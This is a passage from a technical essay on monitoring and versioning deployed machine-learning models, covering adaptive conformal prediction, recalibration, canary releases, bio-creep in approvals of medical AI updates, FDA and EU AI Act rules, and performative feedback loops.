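A prediction set is a set of possible answers that a system gives instead of a single answer. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a shop's ads will get 200 clicks in the next hour, and 90% of its last 1,000 errors were at most 30 clicks. The system then outputs the range from 170 to 230.

This is conformal prediction in its simplest form. If the past hours and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the range has about a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but its larger errors make the ranges wider. In December, when shopping becomes less predictable, the hours are no longer exchangeable, and a margin of 30 clicks might cover the outcome in only 75% of them.

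### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès let the system change how much of the error record its range has to cover. Let α be the target share of misses, here 10%, and α_t the working level at step t. At a working level of 10%, the range covers 90% of the past errors. At 5% it covers 95% of them, so it is wider. After each outcome the system sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises the level by 0.1 points, which narrows it slightly. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the system outputs every possible answer, and if it rises above 1, the system outputs the empty set.

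### Adding up the updates

Over T steps, the updates add up to

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

share of misses − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The share of misses can therefore be far from the target only if the working level has moved a long way, and its range is limited. Below 0, the set contains everything, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level never falls below −γ. By the same reasoning it never rises above 1 + γ. The share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

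(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

If the level starts at 10% and γ is 0.01, this comes to 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 10,000. A gap that large is possible only when there are too few misses. The level can't fall below −1%, so the number of misses never exceeds the expected number by more than 11. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses must therefore lie between 0.9% and 11.1%.

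The limits on α_t are a loop invariant, meaning that they hold at the start and every update preserves them. The proof uses no probability, so it holds even if an opponent sees each range before choosing the outcome, or if engineers refit or replace the model at any step.

The system needs the outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) leaves the level unchanged at steps with no outcome. The equation above then gives the exact share of misses among the steps with outcomes, but extending it to the other steps requires another assumption.

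A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the system less stable. With γ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is one percentage point, but one miss lowers the level from 10% to 1%, and a second consecutive miss makes the next set contain every possible outcome. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments.

### A test on stock prices

In one experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of stocks, measured as the square of each day's relative price change. They refitted a standard financial model every day on the last 1,250 trading days and compared the adaptive rule with a version that kept the working level at 10%. The bound doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular year, so they also measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days.

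The fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90% on several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage varied no more than it would if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in the main comparison from a set of 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the comparison makes it look worse than it usually was. The adaptive version performed well on all 12.

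The method's performance depended on how the researchers measured errors. They divided each error by the predicted volatility, which keeps errors from calm and turbulent periods comparable. Without this division, coverage varied much more from period to period, although the long-run bound was the same.

### Ninety percent coverage from a useless rule

A system can satisfy the bound without making informative predictions. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that outputs the set of all possible answers nine times in ten and the empty set the tenth time, which gives exactly 90% coverage on any data.

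Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish how far average coverage is from the target from how far coverage is from the target at each step, on average. The useless rule's average coverage is on target, but its chance of covering the outcome is 10 points too high at nine steps and 90 points too low at the tenth, so the average gap per step is 18 points.

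The adaptive rule can turn into this useless rule when the model behind it breaks. Suppose a bug records every past error as zero, so the range shrinks to the single predicted number, which is never exactly right. With γ = 0.01, the first 12 outcomes are misses, which push the working level below 0. The system then outputs every possible answer until the level climbs back to 0, when it misses again. It soon settles into a repeating cycle of one miss followed by nine sets that contain every possible answer. Coverage is 89.0% after 1,000 steps and 89.9% after 10,000.

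The effect is milder on real data. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona tested several methods on American Express's share price, with a target of 95%, in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026). A self-tuning version of the adaptive rule covered 95.6% of outcomes, but at least a tenth of its ranges were infinitely wide. Their own method covered only 93.2% but produced no infinite ranges. They call coverage on its own a meaningless metric.

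### Getting each moment right

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces the self-tuning version. This version runs eight copies of the adaptive rule with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. This lets it react faster after an abrupt change and bounds its error over shorter periods. In exchange, its long-run coverage can settle slightly off target with the recommended constant settings, though the difference was too small to matter in the paper's examples.

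Bastani and colleagues objected that the original rule might reach 90% coverage only by swinging between ranges that are too wide and too narrow. If so, coverage would be too high at low working levels and too low at high ones. Gibbs and Candès grouped the steps by working level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups. This is good evidence against the objection for the stocks they tested, but they grouped only levels between 0 and 1, which left out the steps where the level was negative and the range included every possible value.

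Bastani and colleagues propose a method whose guarantee includes this check. Coverage must be 90% separately for each setting of the threshold that determines the set, and within each of many overlapping groups of cases, much as multicalibration requires for probabilities. The useless rule fails because its full sets always cover the outcome and its empty sets never do. But in Gibbs and Candès's simulations, the method adapted poorly when the data shifted.

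Another cause of slow adaptation is that, after a shift, most of the recorded errors come from older versions of the model. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all the errors in a recent window each time the model updates. In a simulation where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly, recomputing made the average range 30% narrower with the same type of model and moved coverage from 95.5% to 90.5%, against a target of 90%. The method works only for models whose past errors can be recomputed by a shortcut formula, which excludes most neural networks.

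### The price of a tight bound

Enforcing long-run coverage also has a drawback when nothing is wrong. A perfect method with a 10% chance of a miss at every step would average 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 30. About a third of the time it would have more than 1,011 misses, a total the adaptive rule with γ = 0.01 never exceeds. The rule therefore has to adjust for chance misses as it would for a real fault, so its ranges keep changing width even on stable data.

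Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this cost is unavoidable. They require the share of misses to stay within κT^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence, where a larger β means a stricter requirement. Then they ask how far coverage at individual steps must stray from the target when the data are in fact stable. Ignoring constants, the best achievable total over T steps is

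√T for β ≤ 1/2, and T^β for β > 1/2.

The √T term comes from learning from data, and even an unconstrained method has it. Enforcing the requirement therefore doesn't make the total grow any faster when β is at most 1/2. For larger β, the requirement allows less variation in the number of misses than occurs naturally, and the term from enforcing it dominates. The adaptive rule with a constant step size has β = 1, the strictest case.

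Gui and colleagues reach the best rate with a simple design. The system uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next outcome could break the requirement. In that case, it outputs either every possible outcome or none. In simulations with stable data and β = 0.3, these overrides had almost no downside, but the requirement was loose. With their κ of 0.5, it allows a deviation of 3.2 percentage points after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive rule.

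### Why an enforced property is poor evidence

A measurement is evidence that a model is sound to the extent that a sound model is more likely to produce it than a broken one. Suppose engineers measure coverage between 89% and 91% over 10,000 independent cases. Without any correction, a model whose ranges have a true coverage of 90% produces such a result about 99.9% of the time, and one with a true coverage of 80% practically never does, so the result distinguishes the two models very well. With the adaptive rule and γ = 0.01, both models always produce such a result, so engineers can't use it to tell which model they have.

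The same is true of any property that a correction mechanism enforces. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C with a window open, so how long the heating runs is a better sign of the open window than the temperature. When training a logistic regression makes the predicted clicks add up to the observed ones, engineers learn little from measuring prediction bias on the training data.

The bound follows from arithmetic, so coverage outside it means that the correction itself is faulty, perhaps because the system has lost outcomes or counted them twice. Engineers should therefore keep checking coverage, but as a test of the corrector.

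### Automatic recalibration

A click model with automatic recalibration has the same problem. Suppose the system adds a correction b to the log-odds of every prediction and updates it after each display:

b_{t+1} = b_t + η(y_t − p_t),

where p_t is the corrected probability, y_t is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. Adding up the updates as before gives

prediction bias = (b_1 − b_{T+1})/(ηT).

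The bias of the corrected predictions fades as long as b stays within some limits, whatever the model does. If η is 0.01 and b has moved from 0 to −0.5 over a million displays, the bias is 0.005 percentage points. Yet a correction of −0.5 means that the model's own odds are now about 65% too high. (Gui and colleagues mention 2025 work on "gradient equilibrium", which connects cancellation of this kind to online calibration.)

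Recalibration can also spread an error, as when a factor of 0.8 made the accurate desktop predictions too low in the earlier example. With the bug that doubles one country's predictions, a corrector with a single factor settles at 17/18.7, or 0.91. The overall bias is then zero, but predictions for every other country are 9% too low.

The overall factor wouldn't necessarily reveal the bug. In the Avazu log, a model still predicting Monday's click rate on Tuesday would need a factor of 0.84, a larger correction than the bug requires. The engineers would learn more by calculating a separate factor for each country. It is 0.5 in the affected country and 1 in the others, whereas a general fall in clicks would move all the factors in the same direction.

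### What to watch instead

Engineers can measure what the corrector has to do to keep the property true, or what would happen without it.

| Mechanism | Property it enforces | Measurements that remain informative |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run coverage | Width of the ranges, working level, share of sets that are full or empty |
| Automatic recalibration | Zero overall prediction bias | Bias before correction, size of the correction, factor needed in each slice |
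| Spam threshold learned from held-out data | 99% precision | The threshold, share of spam that the filter still catches |

These measurements require the system to save its uncorrected predictions. Engineers can also set an action limit on the corrector, such as an alert when the recalibration factor falls outside 0.8 to 1.25.

The working level can return to normal while the ranges remain wide. Suppose the errors in hourly clicks grow in December, and a range must now extend 50 clicks each way to cover 90% of outcomes. The working level drops at first, perhaps to 4%, because the record of the last 1,000 errors still includes those from before the change. After about six weeks, all 1,000 come from the new period, and the level returns to 10%. An engineer who watched only the level would conclude that the problem had passed, although the ranges are still much wider than before.

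Width is harder to interpret. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), a large set may mean that the model is truly uncertain or that the conformal method is inefficient on that data. The outcomes may also have become harder for any model to predict. Running a second model on the same data helps separate these causes. In Jun and Ohn's simulation, two systems had nearly the same coverage, 90.5% and 91.4%, but their average widths were 2.9 and 6.3. Both systems predicted the same outcomes, so the wider ranges can't be due to harder data.

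Engineers can also measure coverage with the correction switched off. The drift detector of Liang and colleagues holds the margin of error fixed for a period and counts how often outcomes fall within it. If the margin is 30 clicks and the target is 90%, about 360 of 400 outcomes should fall within the margin. A count of 320 would be more than six standard deviations too low, if the hourly outcomes are independent. The detector checks every possible starting point within the period, so that earlier good coverage can't hide a recent drop. When it finds a shift, the system recalibrates on new data. Prinster and colleagues' method also separates correction from monitoring. It reweights past cases to maintain coverage and uses conformal test martingales to raise alarms.

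Liang and colleagues prove that their system keeps coverage at individual steps about as close to the target as any method of its type can. But the proof uses very high alarm thresholds. With a 90% target, the detector cannot raise an alarm in the first 9,840 steps, which is more than a year of hourly data, and after that it would still need at least 7,500 misses. In practice, engineers would have to choose lower thresholds and measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

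## How should each new version be tested, and against which earlier one?

Adaptive conformal inference brings long-run coverage to its target whichever model is running, so engineers can't use that coverage to choose between a new model and the old one. They need to compare the two another way before each release. If a system retrains on a schedule, each retraining produces a new version. If it learns continuously, engineers can save a copy of the weights at intervals, such as every hour, and treat each copy as a version.

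### Validation, canary release and rollback

Breck and colleagues recommend validating each model before it goes into use. A program measures the model's error on held-out cases, then approves or rejects the model. They suggest two limits for each important slice of the data. For example, the error must be below 5% and less than one percentage point higher than in the previous release.

Suppose the error on a slice starts at 2% and each release adds 0.9 points. The first three releases bring it to 4.7% and pass both checks. The fourth would bring the error to 5.6%, so the 5% limit blocks that release. If engineers compared each release only with the one before, the error could keep rising by 0.9 points per release.

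Held-out cases are always older than the live requests a model will face. A model's error on them may also be a poor guide to what the engineers care about, such as sales. Breck and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a small share of users a deliberately worsened model. If its error on the held-out cases is clearly higher but sales stay the same, that error is a poor guide to sales.

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version while the old version serves the rest. Engineers increase the share gradually if the new version behaves well. A canary release can catch a mismatch between a model and the servers that run it. Suppose engineers rewrite one operation in the training software to make it faster. Models trained afterward need the new operation, and a server with older software will fail to load them. Validation on updated machines would miss this problem.

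A canary also makes the comparison fairer, because both versions serve the same kinds of users at the same time. In the Avazu log, the click rate fell by three points between the Monday and the Tuesday. If an engineer had replaced a model that night, the new version would probably have looked worse even if it was better.

However, a canary can detect only differences that are large compared with its sampling error. Suppose users click on 3% of displays under the old version and 2.85% under the new one, a loss of one click in 20. Engineers need about 100,000 displays from the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a test at the 5% level. If each of the 100,000 requests per second to Google's click model led to one display, a canary with 1% of the traffic would collect that many in 100 seconds. At a shop where the canary gets 1,000 displays an hour, it would take about four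 days, and a system that releases a version every five hours would have produced 20 more by then.

| Stage | What it can catch first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Large errors on known cases, before they affect any user | Models that live servers can't load; changes since the held-out data |
| Canary release | Failures on live servers and traffic, while most users still have the old version | Small losses, slow decline, errors in rare groups |
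| Live monitoring | Changes in the world or the data supply after release | Errors whose outcomes come late or never |

When monitoring reveals a problem, engineers can roll the system back to an earlier version. Breck and colleagues advise practicing this in normal conditions, because operators will otherwise do it for the first time in an emergency. With a learning system, the version just before the current one may have the same fault. In the earlier example, a service started losing phone clicks at 14:00. If engineers discover this at 17:00, the versions saved at 15:00 and 16:00 have also learned from the faulty log. The engineers need the last version from before 14:00, and they have to exclude the faulty records from the next training run. Breck and colleagues also advise recording the exact code behind each model, so that engineers can retrain it on corrected data. But rollback doesn't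 help if the world has changed, because the earlier version is then even more out of date.

### A score set by the weakest area

Breck and colleagues turn their 28 tests into a score. There are seven tests in each of four areas: data, model development, infrastructure (which includes validation, canary releases and rollback) and monitoring. The monitoring tests check that:

- engineers hear about changes in the systems that supply their data
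- inputs match the schema in training and in live use
- each input has the same value in training and in live use
- the model is not too old
- training produces no invalid or implausible numbers
- training speed, response time and memory use have not worsened
- the quality of live predictions has not worsened.

Breck and colleagues distinguish sudden drops from "slow leaks". Comparing memory use with the previous version would reveal a sudden jump, but catching an increase of 1% per version requires a limit that engineers set in advance.

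A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four totals for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team that has automated every test in the first three areas, but runs only one monitoring test, and that one by hand, has totals of 7, 7, 7 and 0.5, so its final score is 0.5. Breck and colleagues interpret that score as a warning of possible serious gaps in reliability. A score above 3 indicates strong automated testing, and one above 5 is exceptional.

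Taking the minimum makes sense because perfect data checks don't help engineers notice that live predictions have become worse. But, as Breck and colleagues acknowledge, an engineer's work often leaves the score unchanged. The team in the example could triple its score by automating a second monitoring test, but improving its data checks would add nothing. All tests also carry equal weight, although some failures do much more harm than others. Breck and colleagues checked their interpretations of the scores against people's impressions of systems at Google, but they don't report whether systems with higher scores failed less often.

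Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the tests they use. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, though at least half the teams did something toward most of them. Few teams tested the whole pipeline from data to live predictions, and those that did often left out training. Canary releases were common, mainly because the teams' release software made them easy. One team without such software had tried a canary once and found it so painful that it would never do so again. Several teams thought they needed no monitoring of their own because the engineers of a larger system that used their predictions would notice any problem. Breck and colleagues reply that a small system's errors can go unnoticed in the larger system's noise.

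The interviews suggest that shared tools matter more than good intentions. Breck and colleagues scored a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's shared software for training pipelines, as "reasonably tested" before a team added anything of its own. But the interviews covered only Google, which published them in 2017.

### The first version, the latest, or all of them?

Comparing versions is harder because training involves chance. Breck and colleagues report that training twice on the same data often produces different models, even when engineers fix the random numbers, because several processes running at once may handle the data in a different order. They therefore advise against "golden tests", which compare a partly trained model with the saved results of an earlier one. When such a test fails, it gives little clue to the cause, and engineers may simply overwrite the saved results.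 An earlier version's performance is a better reference than its exact output, but engineers still have to choose which version to use.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this choice for medical software. In their model, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic policy approves or rejects each one. Let m_k(f) be the performance of version f on measure k, where higher is better. A new version g is an acceptable update of f if

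m_k(g) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every k, and m_k(g) > m_k(f) for at least one k.

Here ε is the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in performance that still counts as "no worse". The simulations set ε to 0.05 and measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears).

In one simulation, each proposed version loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one version to the next. A manufacturer might propose such versions in good faith, for example by simplifying the software or using cheaper measurements. The table compares the true performance of each version with that of the first version and the latest one.

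| Update | Change in sensitivity since the first version | Change in specificity since the first version | Acceptable compared with the latest? | Acceptable compared with the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | Yes | No |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Yes | No |

Every pair of updates worsens both measures by 0.0125, so 20 updates worsen them by 0.125. Each update passes because it improves something and its loss is only half the margin. Researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only had to be no worse than the one before. If the margin is ε, comparing each new version with the latest one can permit a total loss of nε on a measure after n updates. Always comparing with the first version limits the true loss to ε, except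 when sampling error leads to a mistake.

Engineers could keep the latest version as the reference and shrink the margin, but this takes far more data. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87%. Suppose its manufacturer has an equally good new version and wants to show, in a test at the 5% level, that the new version's sensitivity is no more than five percentage points below 87%. About 280 scans with a confirmed blockage give an 80% chance of success. Limiting the total loss over 20 updates to five points requires a margin of 0.25 points per update, and each test then needs about 112,000 such scans for the same chance of success.

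The first version is a poor reference once the software has improved. Breck and colleagues' suggestion to base quality thresholds on performance at launch has this weakness. Feng and colleagues simulated versions that improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. The policy that compared each version with the first approved many of the declines, because even the poor versions were better than the original.

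Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far. A version that is clearly worse than the best one so far then fails, however much better it is than the first. The policy also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps below 0.2. If it divides this allowance evenly among 15 proposals, each has a 1.3% chance of a false approval, compared with 5% in the simpler policies. It doesn't have to divide the allowance again among the earlier versions, because it tests the new version against them from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. A bad version can therefore be approved only if it wrongly passes the test against the first version it should lose to.

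The table gives specificity, and sensitivity followed a similar pattern. The first two columns are for the last approved version. The other two are averages over the whole run, which reflect how quickly each policy approved improvements.

| Policy | Steady deterioration, final | Alternating, final | Retraining on growing data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
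| Approve everything | – | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.753 |

When versions steadily deteriorated, comparing each new version with the latest one led to bio-creep, and the policy approved about nine updates. Comparing with the first version or with all approved versions prevented this. When good and poor versions alternated, comparing with the latest worked well, probably because the poor versions were worse on both measures and so failed the requirement to improve on at least one. Only comparing with all approved versions worked well in both cases.

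That protection costs about two percentage points of average specificity compared with the latest-version policy in the last two columns. Compared with approving everything, it costs about seven points when the model retrains on growing data, and about four when the improvements are large. Patients would bear this cost while they wait for better software. But the delay was temporary, since the final versions under all the policies that allowed updates were within about half a percentage point of each other in these two simulations. (The text of the paper mentions a final gap of 4% between two policies in the last simulation, but its table of results shows almost none.)

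Feng and colleagues also tested a policy that grants extra allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous best. It counts these proven improvements instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equivalent versions. This policy was slightly faster when improvements were large, averaging 0.757 instead of 0.753.

Feng and colleagues ran each of these simulations 50 times, and they designed the steady deterioration to go undetected by the latest-version policy. The results therefore show that bio-creep can happen, but not how often it happens in real software. The comparison with all versions also cannot protect patients forever, because a policy that limited the total number of bad approvals over an unlimited period would use up its allowance and eventually stop approving good versions. Feng and colleagues suggest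 that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### When the better version keeps changing

All these comparisons assume that a version that performs better on recent data will also perform better after release. Suppose one version suits winter patients and another suits summer patients. The summer version would perform better in a test on data from June to August, but it would be released as summer ends.

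Feng and colleagues simulated this with performance that rose and fell in regular waves. When the waves of the old and new versions moved together, the policy of comparing each new version with all approved versions still worked, because the worse version was worse at every step. But when the waves moved in opposite directions, the policy approved versions that were temporarily better but worse on average. Average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. They advise checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using the policy.

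Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, deals with this by learning which approval strategy works. The strategies range from approving every version at once to testing each one carefully. The system can also abstain from a prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, at a fixed cost δ. It gives each strategy a weight and updates it after every batch of outcomes:

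new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss),

where λ sets the speed of learning and the weights always add up to 1. Suppose λ is 1.6, the average value in Feng's simulations, and two strategies start with equal weights. If one has a loss of 0.1 and the other 0.3, their weights become 58% and 42% after one step. After five such steps, they are 83% and 17%. The system then blends the versions that the strategies favor.

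Abstaining allows a guarantee that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, even if the data change in response to approvals. But the guarantee assumes a known limit on how much any version's loss can rise from recent levels to the next step. The guarantee is also loose. Feng's simulations set ε at 60% of δ, so the guaranteed limit was 1.6 times the loss from abstaining on every case.

The measured results were better than the guarantee. In each of the four simulations, a system that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy, though no single fixed strategy was best in all four. In one simulation, the data shifted whenever a conventional test approved a new version, so each new version was worse than abstaining. In another, the data never changed and new versions kept improving.

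Feng then simulated a manufacturer that retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in the hospital, using records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients between 2009 and 2019. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method gave about 0.08. On Yelp reviews, the method was slightly worse than repeated conventional tests. A simple policy therefore did best on both sets of real data, but it was a different policy each time, and a manufacturer would have had to choose it in advance. The hospital records also show less change than really occurred, because the researchers who released them had shifted the dates at random to protect patients' privacy.

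Feng's method tracks a single measure of loss, so it could improve average performance while harming a small group of patients. It also needs true outcomes from a representative sample at every step.

### What regulators let manufacturers change

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US rules for medical devices assume a device stays largely the same after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates it. Manufacturers generally have to make a further submission when a device needs to change, which would be impractical for software that retrains every month.

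The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

| Part of the plan | Content | Invented example for ContaCT |
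|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain every quarter on more brain scans |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them | Compare with all approved versions on new scans, with a margin of 0.05 |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | A missed blockage delays treatment, so a specialist still reads every scan |

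The FDA's 2024 edition divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The example plan wouldn't cover adding patients' medical records as an input to ContaCT. Feng and colleagues say this kind of change needs special care, because both the records and the gaps in them are likely to change over time.

A change control plan sets a fixed procedure for changing the model, so how much it protects patients depends on that procedure. If the plan compared each new version only with the latest one, a manufacturer could follow it perfectly and still allow bio-creep. The 2019 FDA discussion paper that proposed these plans gave no specific designs for the approval policy, and Feng and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.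 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter that found most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. The first version may also be a weak reference. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Even if a new version is no worse than the first at reading scans, we may not know whether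 the first helped patients.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea. A high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market, and normally needs a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) doesn't count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The article doesn't set a margin or specify a reference version, so the provider has to propose both.

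Article 15 comes closer to stating an invariant. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and the instructions must state the accuracy level. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. But it doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and consistent performance could mean a constant error rate or a constant advantage over some simpler method. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other when the world becomes harder to predict.

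The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that target job advertisements, but not click models in general. As adopted, the Act had most high-risk rules start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the high-risk rules did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

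### Who monitors the devices in use?

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan for collecting and analyzing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. They must use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can read it alongside the list of planned changes.

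The FDA has been considering how much monitoring to ask for. In its request for comments, the agency warned that tests on old data or fixed benchmarks don't effectively predict how devices behave in live use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. It also asked what should trigger a response and what the response should be. The trade group AdvaMed opposed new requirements for all devices, MedTech Dive reported, arguing that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for monitoring and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. Asking for less monitoring of low-risk devices is reasonable, but a manufacturer's quality procedures don't automatically give it true outcomes from the hospitals that use its software. In October 2026, the FDA planned to finalize its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming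 year (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has also contracted the healthcare nonprofit ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices, as ECRI (2026) announced on December 3, 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan for an advisory group of US hospitals, an analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available soon. Data from many hospitals could reveal a decline too small for any one of them to detect. If each hospital had 50 cases a month with known outcomes, 40 hospitals would have 2,000. But if manufacturers update their devices during the year, the analysts will need to record which version produced each result. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of an update for a change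 in the patients, or miss a bad version because a good one followed it.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals, before introducing a device, to decide who has the authority to act. Someone has to be able to override it immediately, suspend it across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again. A hospital may not be able to restore an earlier version itself, so its staff also need to know how to work without the device until the manufacturer restores one.

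## What happens when the system influences the outcomes that judge it?

A hospital installs a model so that doctors will act on its warnings, and if they act well, fewer patients fall ill. The outcomes in the log then depend partly on the model, but a comparison of two versions usually assumes that neither version affects the outcomes.

### Direct and hidden feedback loops

Sculley and colleagues define a direct feedback loop as one in which a model influences which data it will later train on. Suppose two yarn ads compete for one position, and users would click on either 10% of the time. The click model estimates 12% for the first and 8% for the second. If the bids per click are equal, the first ad always wins, and users click on 10% of its displays instead of the predicted 12%. Retraining corrects that estimate to 10%. But the second ad still loses every auction, so its estimate stays at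 8%. The measured prediction bias is now zero even though the second estimate is still wrong, because the measurement covers only the ads that were shown.

Bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them, are the correct remedy in theory, but Sculley and colleagues warn that they may not scale to the number of possible actions in real systems. They suggest adding some randomness or isolating some data from the model's influence. If the second ad appeared at random on 1% of 100,000 pages, it would get about 100 clicks where the model predicted 80, a gap of more than twice the sampling error.

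In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the reviews improve, users may click on the products more, which changes the first system's data even though its engineers did nothing. Such loops can also connect separate companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's model can move the prices that another firm's model learns from. The cause is hard to trace because no single team has both systems' logs.

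### A correct warning that looks wrong

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A hospital's predictions can lead to treatment that makes them look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of some illness, so 30 of them would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, which prevents half the cases, and 15 fall ill. The prediction bias is 15 percentage points, more than three times the sampling error. A monitor would raise an alarm even though the model was correct and the treatment it prompted prevented 15 illnesses.

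Automatically retraining the model on these outcomes would make things worse. The retrained model would predict a 15% risk for such patients, so if doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they would stop treating this group.

| Version | Prediction | Do doctors treat? | Ill, out of 100 | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15 | +15 points |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30 | −15 points |
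| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15 | +15 points |

The cycle continues as long as the hospital keeps retraining. No prediction can match the outcomes that follow it, because any prediction above 20% leads to 15 cases and any lower one leads to 30.

### Where retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the cases it helps to produce:

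PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model's weights affect its measured performance in two ways. They determine its predictions, and they influence the data used to evaluate those predictions. Ordinary retraining accounts only for the first effect. It finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced, but deploying the new model changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its own deployment returns the same model.

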